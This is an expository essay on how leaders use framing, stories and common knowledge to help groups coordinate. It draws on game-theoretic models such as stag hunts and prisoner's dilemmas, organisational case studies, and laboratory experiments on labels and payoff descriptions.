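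A coarse frame can help because exact knowledge leads people to defect in every prisoner's dilemma. Take a game with reward *r* = 0.4 and prominence *p* = 0.55. If both players cooperate, each gets 0.22, but a player who defects alone gets 0.27. Two players who see these values exactly will both defect and lose 0.22 each. Two players with a threshold of 0.51 see only a low reward and a high prominence, so they treat the game like any other mixed one and cooperate. Gibbons and colleagues call this a "fog of cooperation".

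A "fog of conflict" can also arise. In a game with *r* = 0.45 and *p* = 0.7, a player does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. But with a threshold of 0.49, both players see a mixed game and defect, so each loses 0.315 instead of gaining 0.315.

The gains from the fog of cooperation depend on players not noticing their exact payoffs. In the game with *r* = 0.4, anyone who noticed them would have a selfish reason to defect. Skyrms's "Foole", by contrast, finds a reason to cooperate by seeing his situation more accurately. A frame seems more fragile if it works by hiding a temptation to defect than if it reveals a long-term interest in cooperating.

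### The leader's problem

Gibbons and colleagues then add a leader who wants to raise the followers' payoffs by moving their threshold. They call a change "incremental" if the followers keep their rule and "radical" if they switch to the other. A radical change can be very small, such as a move from 0.49 to 0.51.

Because the score jumps when the threshold passes one half, a partial change can leave a team worse off. Suppose a team has a threshold of 0.40 and a score of 0.41. If its leader raises the threshold to 0.51, the score rises to 0.86, but if she raises it only to 0.49, the score falls to 0.15. If these were the only two possible results, the attempt would be worth making only if it had more than a 36 percent chance of getting past one half. The leader could also lower the threshold to 0.30, which would raise the score to 0.66 without any change of rule. If she were sure she could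 do that, trying to raise the threshold would be the better choice only with a 71 percent chance of success.

Teams that already cooperate by default risk lowering their threshold too far. A team with a threshold of 0.60 scores 0.74 and would gain from a slightly lower one, but if the leader overshoots to 0.49, the score drops to 0.15. Gibbons and colleagues think a leader may well control the direction of a change but not its size, so a team that does fairly well may be wise to leave its frame alone.

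The early results of a change in frame can also mislead a leader, because people may begin to sort games differently at once but take longer to learn that a different action now works better. Suppose a leader raises a team's threshold from 0.40 to 0.55. Its members now see more games as bad and keep defecting in mixed games until they revise their old rule, so the score falls from 0.41 to about −0.03. Once they learn to cooperate in mixed games, it rises to 0.82. Management researchers call this pattern "worse before better". The reverse can also happen. If a team's threshold slips from 0.60 to 0.48, its score first improves from 0.74 to 0.89, because its members still cooperate by default and see more good games. It then falls to 0.18 when they change their rule.

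### How stories and examples move the threshold

Gibbons and colleagues draw on psychological research about how people form categories to explain how a leader might move the threshold. Members of an organisation remember some examples of good games and some of bad ones, and the threshold lies midway between the averages of the two sets. A leader can shift it by adding an example to either set or by getting people to forget one. IBM's purchase of the software company Lotus, for instance, gave IBM's staff an example of acceptable technology from outside the firm.

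The effect of a new example depends on how many others people already remember. Suppose the bad examples average 0.2 and the good ones 0.76, so that the threshold is 0.48 and the score 0.18. The leader adds the best possible example, with a value of 1, to the good ones. In a new office where staff remember only four good examples, the average of the good examples rises to about 0.81 and the threshold to 0.504. The staff start to cooperate by default, and their score rises to 0.87. In an old office where staff remember ten good examples, the threshold rises only to 0.491, and the score falls from 0.18 to 0.15.

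To push the old office past one half, the leader would need an example with a value above 1.2, which no real case could have. Gibbons and colleagues suggest that parables and allegories provide such examples. But listeners are more likely to dismiss a story as preposterous the more extreme it is, and even from a sensible story they can draw a different lesson from the one the leader intended.

A patient leader might also turn down a small improvement. In a team whose threshold is just below one half, an example that lowers the threshold helps at once. But it also adds to the team's memory and moves the threshold away from the point where the team would begin to cooperate by default, which makes a radical change harder later.

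### What the model assumes

In a single encounter, each situation the players perceive has a dominant action, meaning one that is better whatever the other player does. Neither player has to guess what the other will do, as players in a stag hunt must. The frame changes which game they think they are playing, rather than helping them choose between two equilibria of a game they see in the same way.

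The model comes closer to a stag hunt when the players meet repeatedly. They can then agree to cooperate even in situations that look like prisoner's dilemmas, on the understanding that if anyone defects, both will return to the one-shot rule permanently. Whether this works depends on the frame and on the players' patience. Suppose a payoff in the next round counts for 80 percent of the same payoff now. With a threshold of 0.45, the players each score 1 if both plan to cooperate everywhere and 0.27 if both follow the one-shot rule. If one plans to cooperate and the other follows the one-shot rule, the cooperator scores about 0.13 and the other 0.61. These payoffs form a stag hunt, and cooperating is the better plan if the other player is more than 27 percent likely to cooperate.

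Gibbons and colleagues assume that such a team reaches the best equilibrium its members can perceive, rather than asking which of the two plans it would adopt. Bacharach added the same principle to his theory of focal points, and it raises the same difficulty in a stag hunt. The repeated model therefore shows how a frame limits the agreements that people can imagine keeping, but not how they come to trust each other to keep them.

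Repetition can also reverse which threshold a leader should choose. In a single encounter, raising the threshold from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the score from 0.27 to 0.82. For players as patient as those above, the same change lowers the best score they can sustain from 1 to 0.82. With the lower threshold, returning to the one-shot rule would hurt players so much that the threat of it keeps everyone cooperating. With the higher threshold, the one-shot rule hurts them less, and the threat no longer deters them from defecting when both features are low. The patience needed for full cooperation therefore varies with the frame. With full information, players would cooperate fully only if they valued a payoff in the next round at least 92 percent as much as the same payoff now.

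The leader also has unusual advantages. Gibbons and colleagues assume that she knows the whole model, including her followers' thresholds and how each story will affect their memories, while the followers are not even aware that they have a frame. A real leader who rose through the ranks would probably share her colleagues' categories, and it is hard to see how she would discover them. The model's leader also doesn't have to worry that some people will adopt the new frame and others won't, since all her followers change at the same moment and in the same way. In a stag hunt, doubt about whether others will adopt the new frame could be enough to keep everyone hunting hare.

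Gibbons and colleagues sketch what happens if two people have different frames, as they might after a merger. If one has a threshold of 0.45 and the other 0.70, they choose different actions in about a third of their encounters. The researchers assume that the two then start telling each other truthfully what they see before they act. Because their thresholds add up to more than 1, they would learn to cooperate unless at least three of their four judgements (two each) were low. If the thresholds added up to less than 1, they would learn to defect unless at least three were high. This account doesn't require a leader, but it does require honesty. Someone who sees two low features and expects to defect would gain by reporting high ones, because the report might lead the other to cooperate. Aumann raised the same doubt about promises to hunt stag.

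### Leaders who create common knowledge

Other theorists have explained how leaders coordinate people without changing how anyone sees the game. Companies spend large sums flying managers to headquarters to hear things they could have read in an email. Foss (1999), in *Understanding Leadership*, argued that they do this because a large meeting makes the plan common knowledge.

Suppose a group of four plays a stag hunt with the Montpellier payoffs. The leader emails everyone a plan to hunt stag, and each member reads it with probability 0.9. Even if everyone who reads it is willing to hunt stag, the chance that all three others have read it is only 73 percent. That is below the break-even probability of 80 percent, so a reader who works this out hunts hare. If the leader instead announces the plan at a meeting with everyone in the room, each member can see that the others have heard it.

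Foss defined leadership as the ability to resolve "social dilemmas" by influencing beliefs, a term that for Foss covered coordination problems as well as the prisoner's dilemma. Foss thought economists had concentrated on how leaders settle conflicts of interest and had assumed that the members of a firm could reach whichever equilibrium they wanted. Foss listed three problems that economists overlooked as a result: reaching an equilibrium, choosing among several, and leaving a bad one. Common knowledge of a plan helps most with the first two. It helps less when a group's hunts have always failed, since the members may all know that everyone heard the speech and still doubt that anyone will act on it. Foss allowed that some coordination problems persist despite common knowledge, and thought leaders could deal with these by making the decision themselves. The argument is informal, and Foss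 did not work out when followers would obey such a decision.

### Judgement and clarity

Dewan and Myatt (2008), in *The Qualities of Leadership*, formally model party members who are deciding which policy to support. Each member wants to back the best policy but also to stay close to the party's average position. Nobody knows for certain which policy is best, so the members listen to speeches by several leaders. A leader may misjudge which policy is best, or her listeners may take different meanings from what she says. Dewan and Myatt call good judgement a "sense of direction" and the ability to convey the same message to everyone "clarity of communication".

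They show that each leader's influence on the members is proportional to

1 / (π × judgement error + communication error),

where both errors are variances and π, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight that members put on finding the best policy. The rest of the weight, 1 − π, goes to party unity. Errors of judgement count for less because they mislead everyone in the same direction and so leave the party united. Errors of communication both mislead the members and scatter them.

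Suppose one leader speaks with perfect clarity but judges with an error of 1, while another judges perfectly but communicates with an error of 1. If the members care equally about policy and unity, the clear speaker has twice the influence of the other leader. If they put only a tenth of the weight on policy, the clear speaker has ten times the influence. Dewan and Myatt illustrate the contrast with two British prime ministers, Tony Blair as the better communicator and Gordon Brown as the keener intellect.

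Listeners with limited time ignore the least clear leaders, but they also move on quickly from a very clear one once they have understood her. A leader who wants attention therefore has a reason to be somewhat obscure. When all the leaders can speak clearly and all want attention, they choose the same level of clarity, and that level rises with the members' desire for unity. Members who care more about unity, and so less about finding the best policy, end up closer to that policy because their leaders speak more plainly.

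In this model, a leader gives her followers information and a point to rally around, but she doesn't change the categories in which they think. The followers also have no bad equilibrium to escape, because if everyone knew the best policy, the only equilibrium would be for all of them to support it. In a stag hunt, by contrast, players can know which outcome is best and still fail to reach it. The result about clarity probably still matters for framing, since a story that listeners interpret in different ways cannot give them a shared frame.

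*Leading the Party*, an earlier paper by Dewan and Myatt (2006), uses a model closer to the stag hunt. Party members choose between two policies, and a policy succeeds only if enough of them support it. If neither has enough support, the party splits and everyone gets nothing. When the members know all the payoffs, there are many equilibria, including some in which the party splits. Dewan and Myatt had in mind the British Labour Party of the mid-1990s, which had to choose between Blair's "New Labour" programme and its older ideals.

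When members are unsure which policy is better, one leader's speech can bring them all to the same side. A speech in favour of one policy makes each member think better of it and expect others to do the same, which starts a bandwagon. But a member who considers when her choice would matter has a reason to back the less popular policy, which slows the bandwagon. Her choice matters only if the policy she backs is on the verge of success, and a policy that most people have turned against would get that far only if it were exceptionally good.

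The bandwagon wins if a quantity that Dewan and Myatt call Michels' Ratio, after the sociologist Robert Michels, is greater than 1. The ratio is higher when a policy needs more support to succeed and when individual members are better judges of the party's mood. It is lower when the merits of the policies depend heavily on that mood. A group of leaders who pool their information and give the same message can unite the party if the size of the group multiplied by the ratio exceeds 1. If the ratio is 0.4, for example, three such leaders can unite the party but one can't.

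Leaders can be this effective partly because following them carries no personal risk. Everyone in the party gets the same payoff, so a member who backs a policy that fails loses no more than the members who opposed it. In a stag hunt, by contrast, a hunter who follows a leader to the stag while the others stay behind gets 5, which is less than the others get.

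## The sociology of leaders as makers of shared meaning

In the models of the last section, a leader sends a message and followers receive it with varying accuracy. Sociologists and organisation researchers have paid more attention to what followers do with the message. Many think that leading consists largely of giving people a shared understanding of their situation, yet their case studies often describe followers who rejected the leader's version or turned it into a joke.

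These writers seldom use game theory, so a reader has to work out what they think a leader changes. It could be people's expectations of one another, how much they value the outcomes, which game they believe they are in, or whom they count as "we".

### What is going on here?

In *Frame Analysis* (1974), the sociologist Erving Goffman started from a question that anyone entering a situation has to answer: what is going on? People answer it with ready-made frames, which they use to separate the details that matter from those that don't. EBSCO's *Framing Theory* compares these to picture frames, which also leave things out. Two men trading punches may be fighting, sparring or rehearsing a scene. A bystander might call the police if they think it is a fight, but sit down and watch if they think it is a rehearsal. In game-theoretic terms, the frame determines which game a person thinks is under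 way.

Goffman thought that people in a situation rarely define it themselves. They mostly work out what the situation is supposed to be for them and act on that, which suggests that leaders have little room to define it for others.

Linda Smircich and Gareth Morgan gave leaders a larger role in *Leadership* (1982), which defined leadership as a process in which one or more people "succeed in attempting to frame and define the reality of others". On this view, followers hand over some of their power to interpret events. Because the definition counts only successful attempts, a chief executive whose account of events nobody adopts has not led, and the definition can't serve as evidence that leaders succeed.

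### An insurance company and its wheel

Smircich and Morgan's example is an insurance company whose president launched a drive, Operation June 30th, to clear a backlog of work by that date. He meant to motivate the staff, but many of them saw the drive as evidence that he had neglected deeper problems.

Smircich described a similar misfire in an insurance company formed by a merger, a case Alvesson (2002) retells in *Understanding Organizational Culture*. The chief executive wanted closer cooperation across the company. He spent a lot of time on team-building, urged his managers to share their views openly, and adopted a wheel as the company's symbol to suggest everyone moving in step.

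The managers never seriously discussed the difficult issues in their meetings, despite the invitation. Outside the meetings, staff interpreted the wheel to fit what they already thought, saying the company was like a four-wheeled van with each wheel going its own way at its own speed. Alvesson concludes that the symbol had the opposite of its intended effect, because it strengthened people's sense that the parts of the company had different aims.

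The chief executive was trying to change who counted as "we". Suppose a manager in one of the merged companies is deciding whether to lend staff to the other, which is worthwhile only if the other returns the favour. The wheel shows her what the chief executive hopes for, which she already knew. The joke about the van is better evidence because it shows her what her colleagues expect. Near the break-even point, a little evidence is enough to change her decision. With the payoffs in the Montpellier table, a manager who thinks the others are 85 percent likely to cooperate expects 9.25 from cooperating and 9.06 from playing safe, so she cooperates. If the joke lowers her estimate to 75 percent, she expects 8.75 from cooperating and 8.94 from playing safe, so she plays safe.

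Nobody told the joke in the management meetings, so the chief executive presumably had little chance to answer it. But the staff had doubts before they saw the wheel, and they might have cooperated just as little without it.

Alvesson's second case, from a study by Hentze, concerns a German printing group that sent a young production director to its French subsidiary. His predecessor had risen from the shop floor, knew the machines better than anyone and told people individually what to do. The new director believed in participative management and held regular meetings so that his managers could solve problems together. He was convinced that this was working, and he saw no reason in the production figures to doubt it. Then one of his most respected subordinates wrote to the chief executive to complain that the managers had spent about a quarter of their working time in one month in the director's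 meetings. He wrote that the meetings led to endless discussion and no decisions, and that each manager was responsible only for his own area.

The director had asked "what should we do?" of people who each saw their job as a matter of "what should I do?". Alvesson writes that they understood the principles of the new style only superficially and did not value it. Yet output seems to have held up, so followers can reject a leader's frame without much visible effect on results, and the leader may be the last to find out.

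### Maps, fires and second thoughts

Karl Weick, a social psychologist who studied organisations, called the activity of these followers "sensemaking". People act, look back at what happened, and settle on an account plausible enough to go on with. Weick often told a story about soldiers who got lost in a snowstorm in the Alps and expected to die, until one of them found a map in his pocket. They calmed down, waited out the storm and found their way back to camp, where their officer noticed that the map was of the Pyrenees. Weick got the story from a poem by Miroslav Holub, and it may never have happened. He concluded that when people are lost, any old map will do, because it gets them moving and paying attention.

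Like Lewis's invented story about Charles Street, the map gave everyone the same thing to act on. But the soldiers all wanted to get home, and none of them risked anything by trusting the others to follow the map. A false map would do much less for a stag hunter, who needs to know whether the others will stay at their posts.

Weick's best-known case, published in 1993, is the 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana. With the fire gaining on his crew, the foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire in the grass ahead, lay down in the ashes and called to his men to join him. None did. Thirteen men died, and Dodge survived. This was not a stag hunt, because a man who lay down in the ashes would have been safe whatever the others did. The men could have saved themselves without trusting one another, but they had to understand within seconds why Dodge was lighting a fire, and they could not.

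Most leaders have more time, but the understanding they create may not last. Isabella (1990) found that managers interpret a major change in their organisation in four stages, which she called anticipation, confirmation, culmination and aftermath, and that they have different things to work out at each stage. A leader who explains a change once, at the start, therefore speaks to people who will revise their view of it several times.

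### How movements align frames

Leaders of social movements can't give orders, so they rely more on persuasion. The sociologists David Snow and Robert Benford, with two colleagues, introduced the term "frame alignment" in 1986. As Snow and Benford (2000) restate it, a person's frame is aligned with a movement's when some of her interests, values and beliefs fit the movement's activities, goals and ideology. The 1986 article described four ways to align frames, which have different effects when modeled as a game.

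- Bridging puts a movement in touch with people who already agree with it. They learn that they are not alone, which changes their beliefs about others.
- Amplification strengthens a value they already hold, so that the outcome seems worth more.
- Extension widens the movement's aims to include something that potential supporters care about, which gives them an actual stake in the outcome.
- Transformation replaces their old understanding of the situation, and may change which game they see or whom they regard as "we".

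In *What strikes the responsive chord*, Ketelaars (2016) found that frames appealing to everyday life resonated more with protesters than abstract or technical ones, and that frames blaming a specific person or organisation resonated more than those blaming something vague. But a sympathiser may agree with a protest's message and still stay at home because she expects a small crowd and a large police force. Ketelaars's respondents had already turned out, so the results are better evidence of which frames protesters share than of whether a frame got them there.

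Zuo and Benford (1995) studied the Chinese Democracy Movement of 1989, which grew very quickly before the government ended it by force that June. They argue that economic reforms, crises in the regime, delayed repression and the presence of foreign journalists all helped, but don't explain such rapid mobilisation. The students had few organisational or media resources. They made up for this by taking over existing networks and by framing their cause in ways that fitted ordinary people's experience and familiar Confucian narratives. This is good evidence against the view that a movement's growth depends only on its resources. It is weaker evidence that framing alone caused the mobilisation, because the networks also let people find out who else would come.

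### Social skill

The sociologist Neil Fligstein put the leader's ability to induce cooperation, which he calls "social skill", at the centre of a general theory in *Social Skill and the Theory of Fields* (2001). Skilled people put themselves in others' positions and then offer an interpretation of the situation that appeals to their existing interests and identities. They take whatever the situation allows rather than start with a fixed goal, and often persuade others to want what they can get. The leader in Gibbons and colleagues' model, by contrast, knows from the start what she wants for her followers.

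Fligstein collected the tactics of skilled actors from earlier research. Four of them line up with the four possible changes:

| Tactic | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Convince people that many others are already on board, so that a bandwagon starts | Beliefs about others |
| Persuade people that the available outcome suits their interests | Perceived payoffs |
| Set the agenda, so that some options never come up | The perceived game |
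| Offer groups with different aims a common identity | Who counts as "we" |

The bandwagon needs no more shared meaning than Skyrms's Huntsman did. People can join for different reasons and with different understandings of the project, as long as they expect the others to join. The bandwagon may even depend on exaggeration, since Fligstein notes that skilled actors try to appear to have more support and control than they do.

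Fligstein also remarked that game theorists had resisted the idea of such entrepreneurs, partly because it is hard to imagine a game whose whole point is that somebody transforms it. Gibbons and colleagues later partly modelled this, but their leader changes only how followers sort their games, not the games themselves.

One of Fligstein's cases is General Motors in the 1920s, where the heads of the five product divisions distrusted one another and would not share information or technology. Each feared being blamed for failures he did not control. Alfred Sloan, the company's president, gave each head control of his division's operations and in return kept central control of the finances, which he used to judge their performance. Fligstein describes this structure as the "frame" that made a compromise possible. But Sloan changed what the division heads controlled and how he evaluated them,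 which would have given them new reasons to act differently even if nobody had explained the arrangement appealingly.

The case that framing mattered is stronger in Fligstein's account of the American civil rights movement, which draws on Aldon Morris's history. Black churches supplied the networks and many of the young recruits. Their leaders also had to choose how to present the struggle, and the philosophy of nonviolent protest won out. It fit Christian values and gave participants a positive identity.

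Such an identity can work as a payoff. Suppose that hunting the stag is worth an extra 1 to a hunter, whatever the other does, because she is proud to take part. With the Montpellier payoffs she expects 6 + 5*p* from the stag and 8 + 1.25*p* from the hare, and her break-even probability falls from 80 to 53 percent. If her pride is worth more than 3, she does better hunting the stag even alone, and the coordination problem disappears. If she is proud only of a hunt that both hunters join, an extra 1 lowers her break-even probability to 63 percent, and however proud she is, she still does worse hunting the stag alone than hunting the hare. The civil rights leaders' philosophy may have worked in the first way, since a Christian who feels called to bear witness has reason to march in a small group as well as in a large one.

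Fligstein and McAdam later included a similar mixture in their theory, writing in *A Theory of Fields* that people act from both material and "existential" motives. This seems realistic, but it makes the claim about framing harder to test. If cooperation rises after a leader speaks, the followers may have become more confident in one another, or they may have come to value taking part more.

### The FBI

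For most of its history the Federal Bureau of Investigation mainly investigated crimes, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 its leaders also had to make it capable of preventing terrorism. *Outcome and Process Frames* (Raffaelli, Zuzul and colleagues, 2025) examines how those leaders framed the change. Earlier research on strategic renewal had concentrated on organisations that replace one set of capabilities with another. The FBI, by contrast, still needed its criminal investigators but had to change their place in its priorities.

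The two kinds of frame in the title concern what an organisation is trying to achieve (the outcome) and how it goes about its work (the process), and the FBI's own documents contain both. The Bureau's *Strategic Shifts* describes its mission as moving from "law enforcement" to "national security and law enforcement", which is an outcome frame, and its focus as moving from individual cases to intelligence and threats, which is a process frame. Because the new mission kept law enforcement, it still covered the work of an agent who had spent her career on bank robberies. A handbook for field offices, *The New Field Intelligence* (2008), carries the slogan "One FBI" and describes the vision as neither radical nor insurmountable.

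An agent deciding whether to gather intelligence for other offices or to build cases of her own has something like a stag hunter's problem. Intelligence is worth the effort only if other offices use it and add their own. A description of the Bureau that every office has read may raise her confidence that they will. "One FBI" may also lead her to ask what the Bureau should do instead of what is best for her office. But *Strategic Shifts* also lists a new measure of success, based on impact instead of activity. If her supervisors applied it, her payoffs changed at the same time as the frame. Much else changed in the same years, and Congress gave the Bureau new powers and more money for counterterrorism.

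Not everyone accepted the new approach. In a Daily Signal opinion piece, *Former FBI Leader Calls for Bureau to Return to What Made It Great*, a former Bureau leader complains that in the mid to late 2000s senior officials copied management practices from corporate America, and that these weakened the culture that had made the FBI what it was. This is one insider's view, but the writer had heard the official account and drew the opposite lesson.

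### Who gets the credit, and whose frame wins

In *The Romance of Leadership* (1985), Meindl, Ehrlich and Dukerich argued that people's faith in what leaders can do went far beyond the evidence. They suggested that leadership matters largely as an idea people use to explain how organisations behave and perform. Part of their evidence was that the *Wall Street Journal* gave leaders a larger share of its coverage of companies that were doing well. Laboratory groups also credit leaders with results the leaders did not cause.

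This reverses Smircich and Morgan's argument, since here the followers and the press create the meaning, and the leader is part of what they explain. Smircich herself later became a critic of the field, and with Calás she criticized the rhetoric that had sustained the leadership literature.

An undeserved reputation could still help a group coordinate. If every hunter believes the others will follow the leader, following is the sensible choice, even if the leader's past successes were luck. The reputation would have to be common knowledge, and a single failed hunt might end it.

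Other sceptics hold that power and resources decide whose frame prevails, and Fligstein accepts much of this. He writes that the strongest groups can sometimes impose their frame on everyone else, and that social skill matters less where a field is stable and its rules favour the powerful. He also expects new frames to come from challengers and outsiders, because dominant groups defend the existing order even in a crisis. This casts some doubt on the idea that a group stuck at a bad equilibrium can count on its established leader to reframe the situation.

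Paul DiMaggio's study of the Boston art museum, which Fligstein uses as an example, shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of a frame from the influence of money. In the late nineteenth century, some supporters wanted the museum to educate the public, and it often showed reproductions. Others, whom DiMaggio calls the "aesthetes", wanted a temple of original art. The aesthetes won, and their view flattered the wealthy Bostonians who were paying for the museum. Their frame may have persuaded the donors, or the donors may have picked the frame that suited them.

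Power also makes it hard to tell whether people share a frame or only comply with it. Alvesson warns that employees who use management's language may be pretending to agree because someone is checking. Fischer and Alvesson (2025) argue that what leaders say about purpose and meaning is only loosely connected with what they do. Followers who notice this will treat later speeches as cheap talk.

### What a case study can establish

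Lee Iacocca is a favourite example of a leader who changed a company's culture. He took over the carmaker Chrysler in the late 1970s, when most people expected it to fail. He spoke of a new, debt-free Chrysler in television commercials aimed at both staff and customers. He also got the government to guarantee very large loans, brought the president of the car workers' union onto the board, and cut his own salary from $360,000 to $1. By 1983 the company had repaid the loans early. The management scholars Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer credited Iacocca with turning the culture around.

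Alvesson objects that Trice and Beyer's account never shows this. Being free of debt is a basic aim of any business, and people may work harder for a while because bankruptcy is near. The salary cut matters only through how people interpreted it, and they could have seen it as a publicity stunt, a temporary sacrifice, or proof that everyone was sharing the hardship. Trice and Beyer do not report which interpretation people held. The loan guarantee also complicates their account, because workers who give up wages to save a company lose out if its lenders then abandon it, and a guarantee reduces that risk without changing anyone's frame.

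Careful interpretive work can answer some of Alvesson's questions. By listening to people outside the meetings, a researcher can find out that the wheel has become a van, or that a director's invitation to take part has left his managers anxious. An outsider with only the payoffs and the production figures would miss both. But the researcher can't observe the same company over the same years without the symbol or the speech, and so can't learn from listening how much cooperation the frame added.

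Fligstein's choice of cases also makes it hard to tell how often a good frame works. He acknowledges that he limited his examples to ones in which entrepreneurs were pivotal, and he writes that people who try to transform social structures fail most of the time. To estimate how often framing succeeds, we would also need cases of leaders who offered a good frame and failed, but few people write their histories. Benford (1997), writing more than two decades after *Frame Analysis*, thought it was time for systematic empirical studies of how movements frame their causes.

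## Laboratory tests of labels and descriptions in coordination games

In an experiment, unlike in a case study, researchers can randomly choose which participants see a label or a different description, so the wording is the only systematic difference between the groups.

### One sentence about the environment

In the Montpellier experiment, Dubois and colleagues had 178 students play the stag hunt in 89 pairs, once and then 20 more times with the same partner. Stag had the neutral name "option X" and hare "option Y". Some pairs saw only these names. The others also read one sentence, without explanation, at the end of the instructions and again on the decision screen. Two conditions used the sentence that X, or in the other condition Y, "preserves the environment", and two used the same pair of sentences with "degrades the environment". Nothing in the game affected the environment.

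The table gives the share of pairs in which both partners hunted the same animal. Each condition had 17 or 18 pairs.

| Sentence | Both stag, single round | Both hare, single round | Both stag, 20 rounds | Both hare, 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 17% | 65% | 30% |
| Stag preserves | 47% | 6% | 67% | 28% |
| Hare degrades | 44% | 17% | 90% | 6% |
| Stag degrades | 17% | 44% | 17% | 74% |
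| Hare preserves | 11% | 50% | 24% | 68% |

In the single round, the two sentences that favoured the stag did not raise the share of stag–stag pairs, while the two that favoured the hare cut it from half to between 11 and 17 percent. With so few pairs, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the stag sentences, but not a large one.

The payoffs help to explain why the labels worked in only one direction. Without a label, 67 percent of the students hunted stag, but stag has the higher expected payoff only if more than 80 percent hunt it. A student who correctly guessed 67 percent would have expected 8.33 from the stag and 8.83 from the hare. She already had a reason to hunt hare, and a sentence in favour of hare gave her another. To change her choice, a sentence in favour of stag had to make her expect more than 80 percent to hunt it, and only 71 percent did in the better of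 the two conditions.

Over 20 rounds, split pairs almost disappeared, because partners could respond to each other. A hunter who goes for the stag alone loses 3 in that round, but she gains 2 in every later round if her partner joins her, so two rounds together make up for the loss. Without a label, the split pairs seem, from the averages, to have settled on the stag about as often as on the hare. When the sentence was that hare degrades the environment, nearly all of them seem to have settled on the stag. When it was that stag degrades the environment, they settled on the hare. The labels may therefore have mattered most to pairs that had not yet coordinated.

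Dubois and colleagues conclude that pairs reached whichever equilibrium the label favoured, but their evidence is much stronger for labels favouring the hare than for those favouring the stag. Praising the stag barely changed the share of stag–stag outcomes, even over 20 rounds (67 percent against 65). Condemning the hare raised it to 90 percent, but the strength of this result depends on how one treats a single pair that never reached stag–stag. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 100 if that pair is excluded and 12 times in 100 if it is included, and researchers usually want fewer than 5. For each of the two labels favouring the hare, the figure is about 4 in 1,000.

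The students also filled in a questionnaire about their environmental attitudes. If the sentences had worked by making an option feel virtuous or shameful, students who cared more about the environment should have responded more strongly, but Dubois and colleagues found no sign that they did. This makes it more likely that the sentences changed what the students expected of each other, although a questionnaire may measure these attitudes badly.

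### Competing labels and competing payoffs

A leader's description usually competes with others, and a label may too. Dugar and Shahriar (2012), in *Focal Points and Economic Efficiency*, labelled both options in games with one better and one worse equilibrium. The labels were dates, which Dubois and colleagues list as "Year 2009", "Year 2008" and "Year 1999", and they differed in how close they were to the year of the experiment. When the efficient option's label stood out only a little more than the other label, it mostly failed to raise earnings above what players would get by randomizing with the mixed-equilibrium probabilities. When it stood out much more, earnings rose well above that level. The benefit also shrank as the other option became the safer choice, which is when players most needed help.

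The payoffs themselves can stand out to different degrees. Silva (2024), in *Coordination in stag hunt games*, describes two stag hunts with the same break-even probability, about 54 percent. In the first round, 64 percent of players hunted stag in one game and 81 percent in the other. By round 75, the shares were 50 and 88 percent. Silva attributes the difference to the second game's larger gap between the payoffs of its two equilibria, which drew more attention to the better outcome.

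Silva turned this idea into a score that compares how attractive the stag's payoff is with how attractive the hare's safety is. Players should lean toward the stag when the score is above 1 and toward the hare when it is below 1. The Montpellier payoffs score 0.98, almost even. But Silva found, in data from ten experiments covering 33 payoff tables, that groups needed a bigger advantage to converge on the stag than on the hare. A label that favours the stag therefore needs a stronger effect than one that favours the hare, even in a game that looks balanced. The unlabelled Montpellier pairs did better than this suggests, probably because they kept the same partner for 20 rounds.

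Bodoff (2020), in *The Power of Focal Points is Strong*, put labels in conflict with payoffs. In a typical game, two players earn 5 each if both choose "Blue", 10 each if both choose "Green", and nothing if they differ. Blue is the more popular colour, but Green pays more and is safer, since it is the better choice whenever the other player has more than a one-in-three chance of choosing it.

When the labels referred to nothing, players went for the higher payoff and almost ignored the labels. When Bodoff instead showed them something, such as an image, and had them choose between labels for it, they mostly chose the label that seemed more salient to them, even when the other option paid more and was safer. They considered the payoffs only when the two labels were within roughly 13 percent of each other in salience.

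A description therefore has a much stronger effect when people can connect it with something in front of them. This should encourage a leader whose account of the situation fits what followers can see. But a fitting description can also keep a group at a worse equilibrium. Members of a firm who agree that theirs is "a cut-throat business" may be right and still be worse off for acting on that belief.

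### Describing the same payoffs differently

An experimenter can also leave the options unlabelled and change how she explains the payoffs. Hsee, Imas and Li (2025), in *How Framing Influences Strategic Interactions*, compared two ways of presenting the same payoffs. An "outcome frame" lists the payoffs for every combination of choices. For the Montpellier game, it would start with what each player gets if both hunt stag, then if only one does, and so on. A "relation frame" describes what happens if the players choose the same thing and what happens if they choose differently. In the same game, if both hunt the same animal, each gets 10 for a stag or 8 for a hare, and if they hunt different ones, the hare hunter gets 9.25 and the stag hunter 5.

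People who read the relation frame were more likely to choose the option that was best for both players, in both prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts. Hsee and colleagues attributed the effect to beliefs, since these people were also more confident that their partner would make the same choice.

Such confidence is a good reason to cooperate in a stag hunt, but not for a selfish player in a prisoner's dilemma. The relation frame may have led players to think their partner would do whatever they did, so that only the two matching outcomes seemed possible. That is an error if the two choose independently. In a stag hunt the same error would be useful, because a player who compares only 10 each with 8 each has no reason to hunt hare. Team reasoning starts from a similar comparison but doesn't require the mistaken belief.

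Hsee and colleagues note that experiments usually present games through outcome frames, whereas people in everyday life commonly use relation frames, such as "If we all stay at our posts, we all eat." Laboratory games may therefore understate how readily people cooperate when somebody explains a situation in ordinary language.

Ockenfels and Schier (2019), in *Games as frames*, kept the language neutral and changed which game people dealt with beforehand. They used two games:

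- In a stag hunt, both players get 11 if both hunt stag. A hare hunter always gets 7, and a lone stag hunter gets 1. The break-even probability is 60 percent.
- In a trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives each player 7, or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, so that each gets 11, or takes 14 and leaves 4.

The players' interests mostly agree in the stag hunt, but in the trust game the first player has good reason to be suspicious. Ockenfels and Schier expected this suspicion to carry over.

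In the first study, participants played five games of one kind without learning any results. They then estimated how many people in an earlier experiment had cooperated. Those who had played stag hunts thought 81 percent had hunted stag, while those who had been first players in trust games thought 59 percent had. The same two groups estimated that 67 and 44 percent, respectively, had trusted the other player in a trust game.

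The second study reversed the order. Participants estimated what others had done in five games of one kind, then played a single game themselves. After thinking about stag hunts, 74 percent hunted stag, compared with 45 percent after thinking about trust games. Both groups faced the same payoffs, but the more common choice in each group was also the better one, given how the rest of the group played. When 74 percent of players hunt stag, hunting stag has an expected payoff of 8.4, against 7 for hunting hare. When 45 percent do, its expected payoff is only 5.5.

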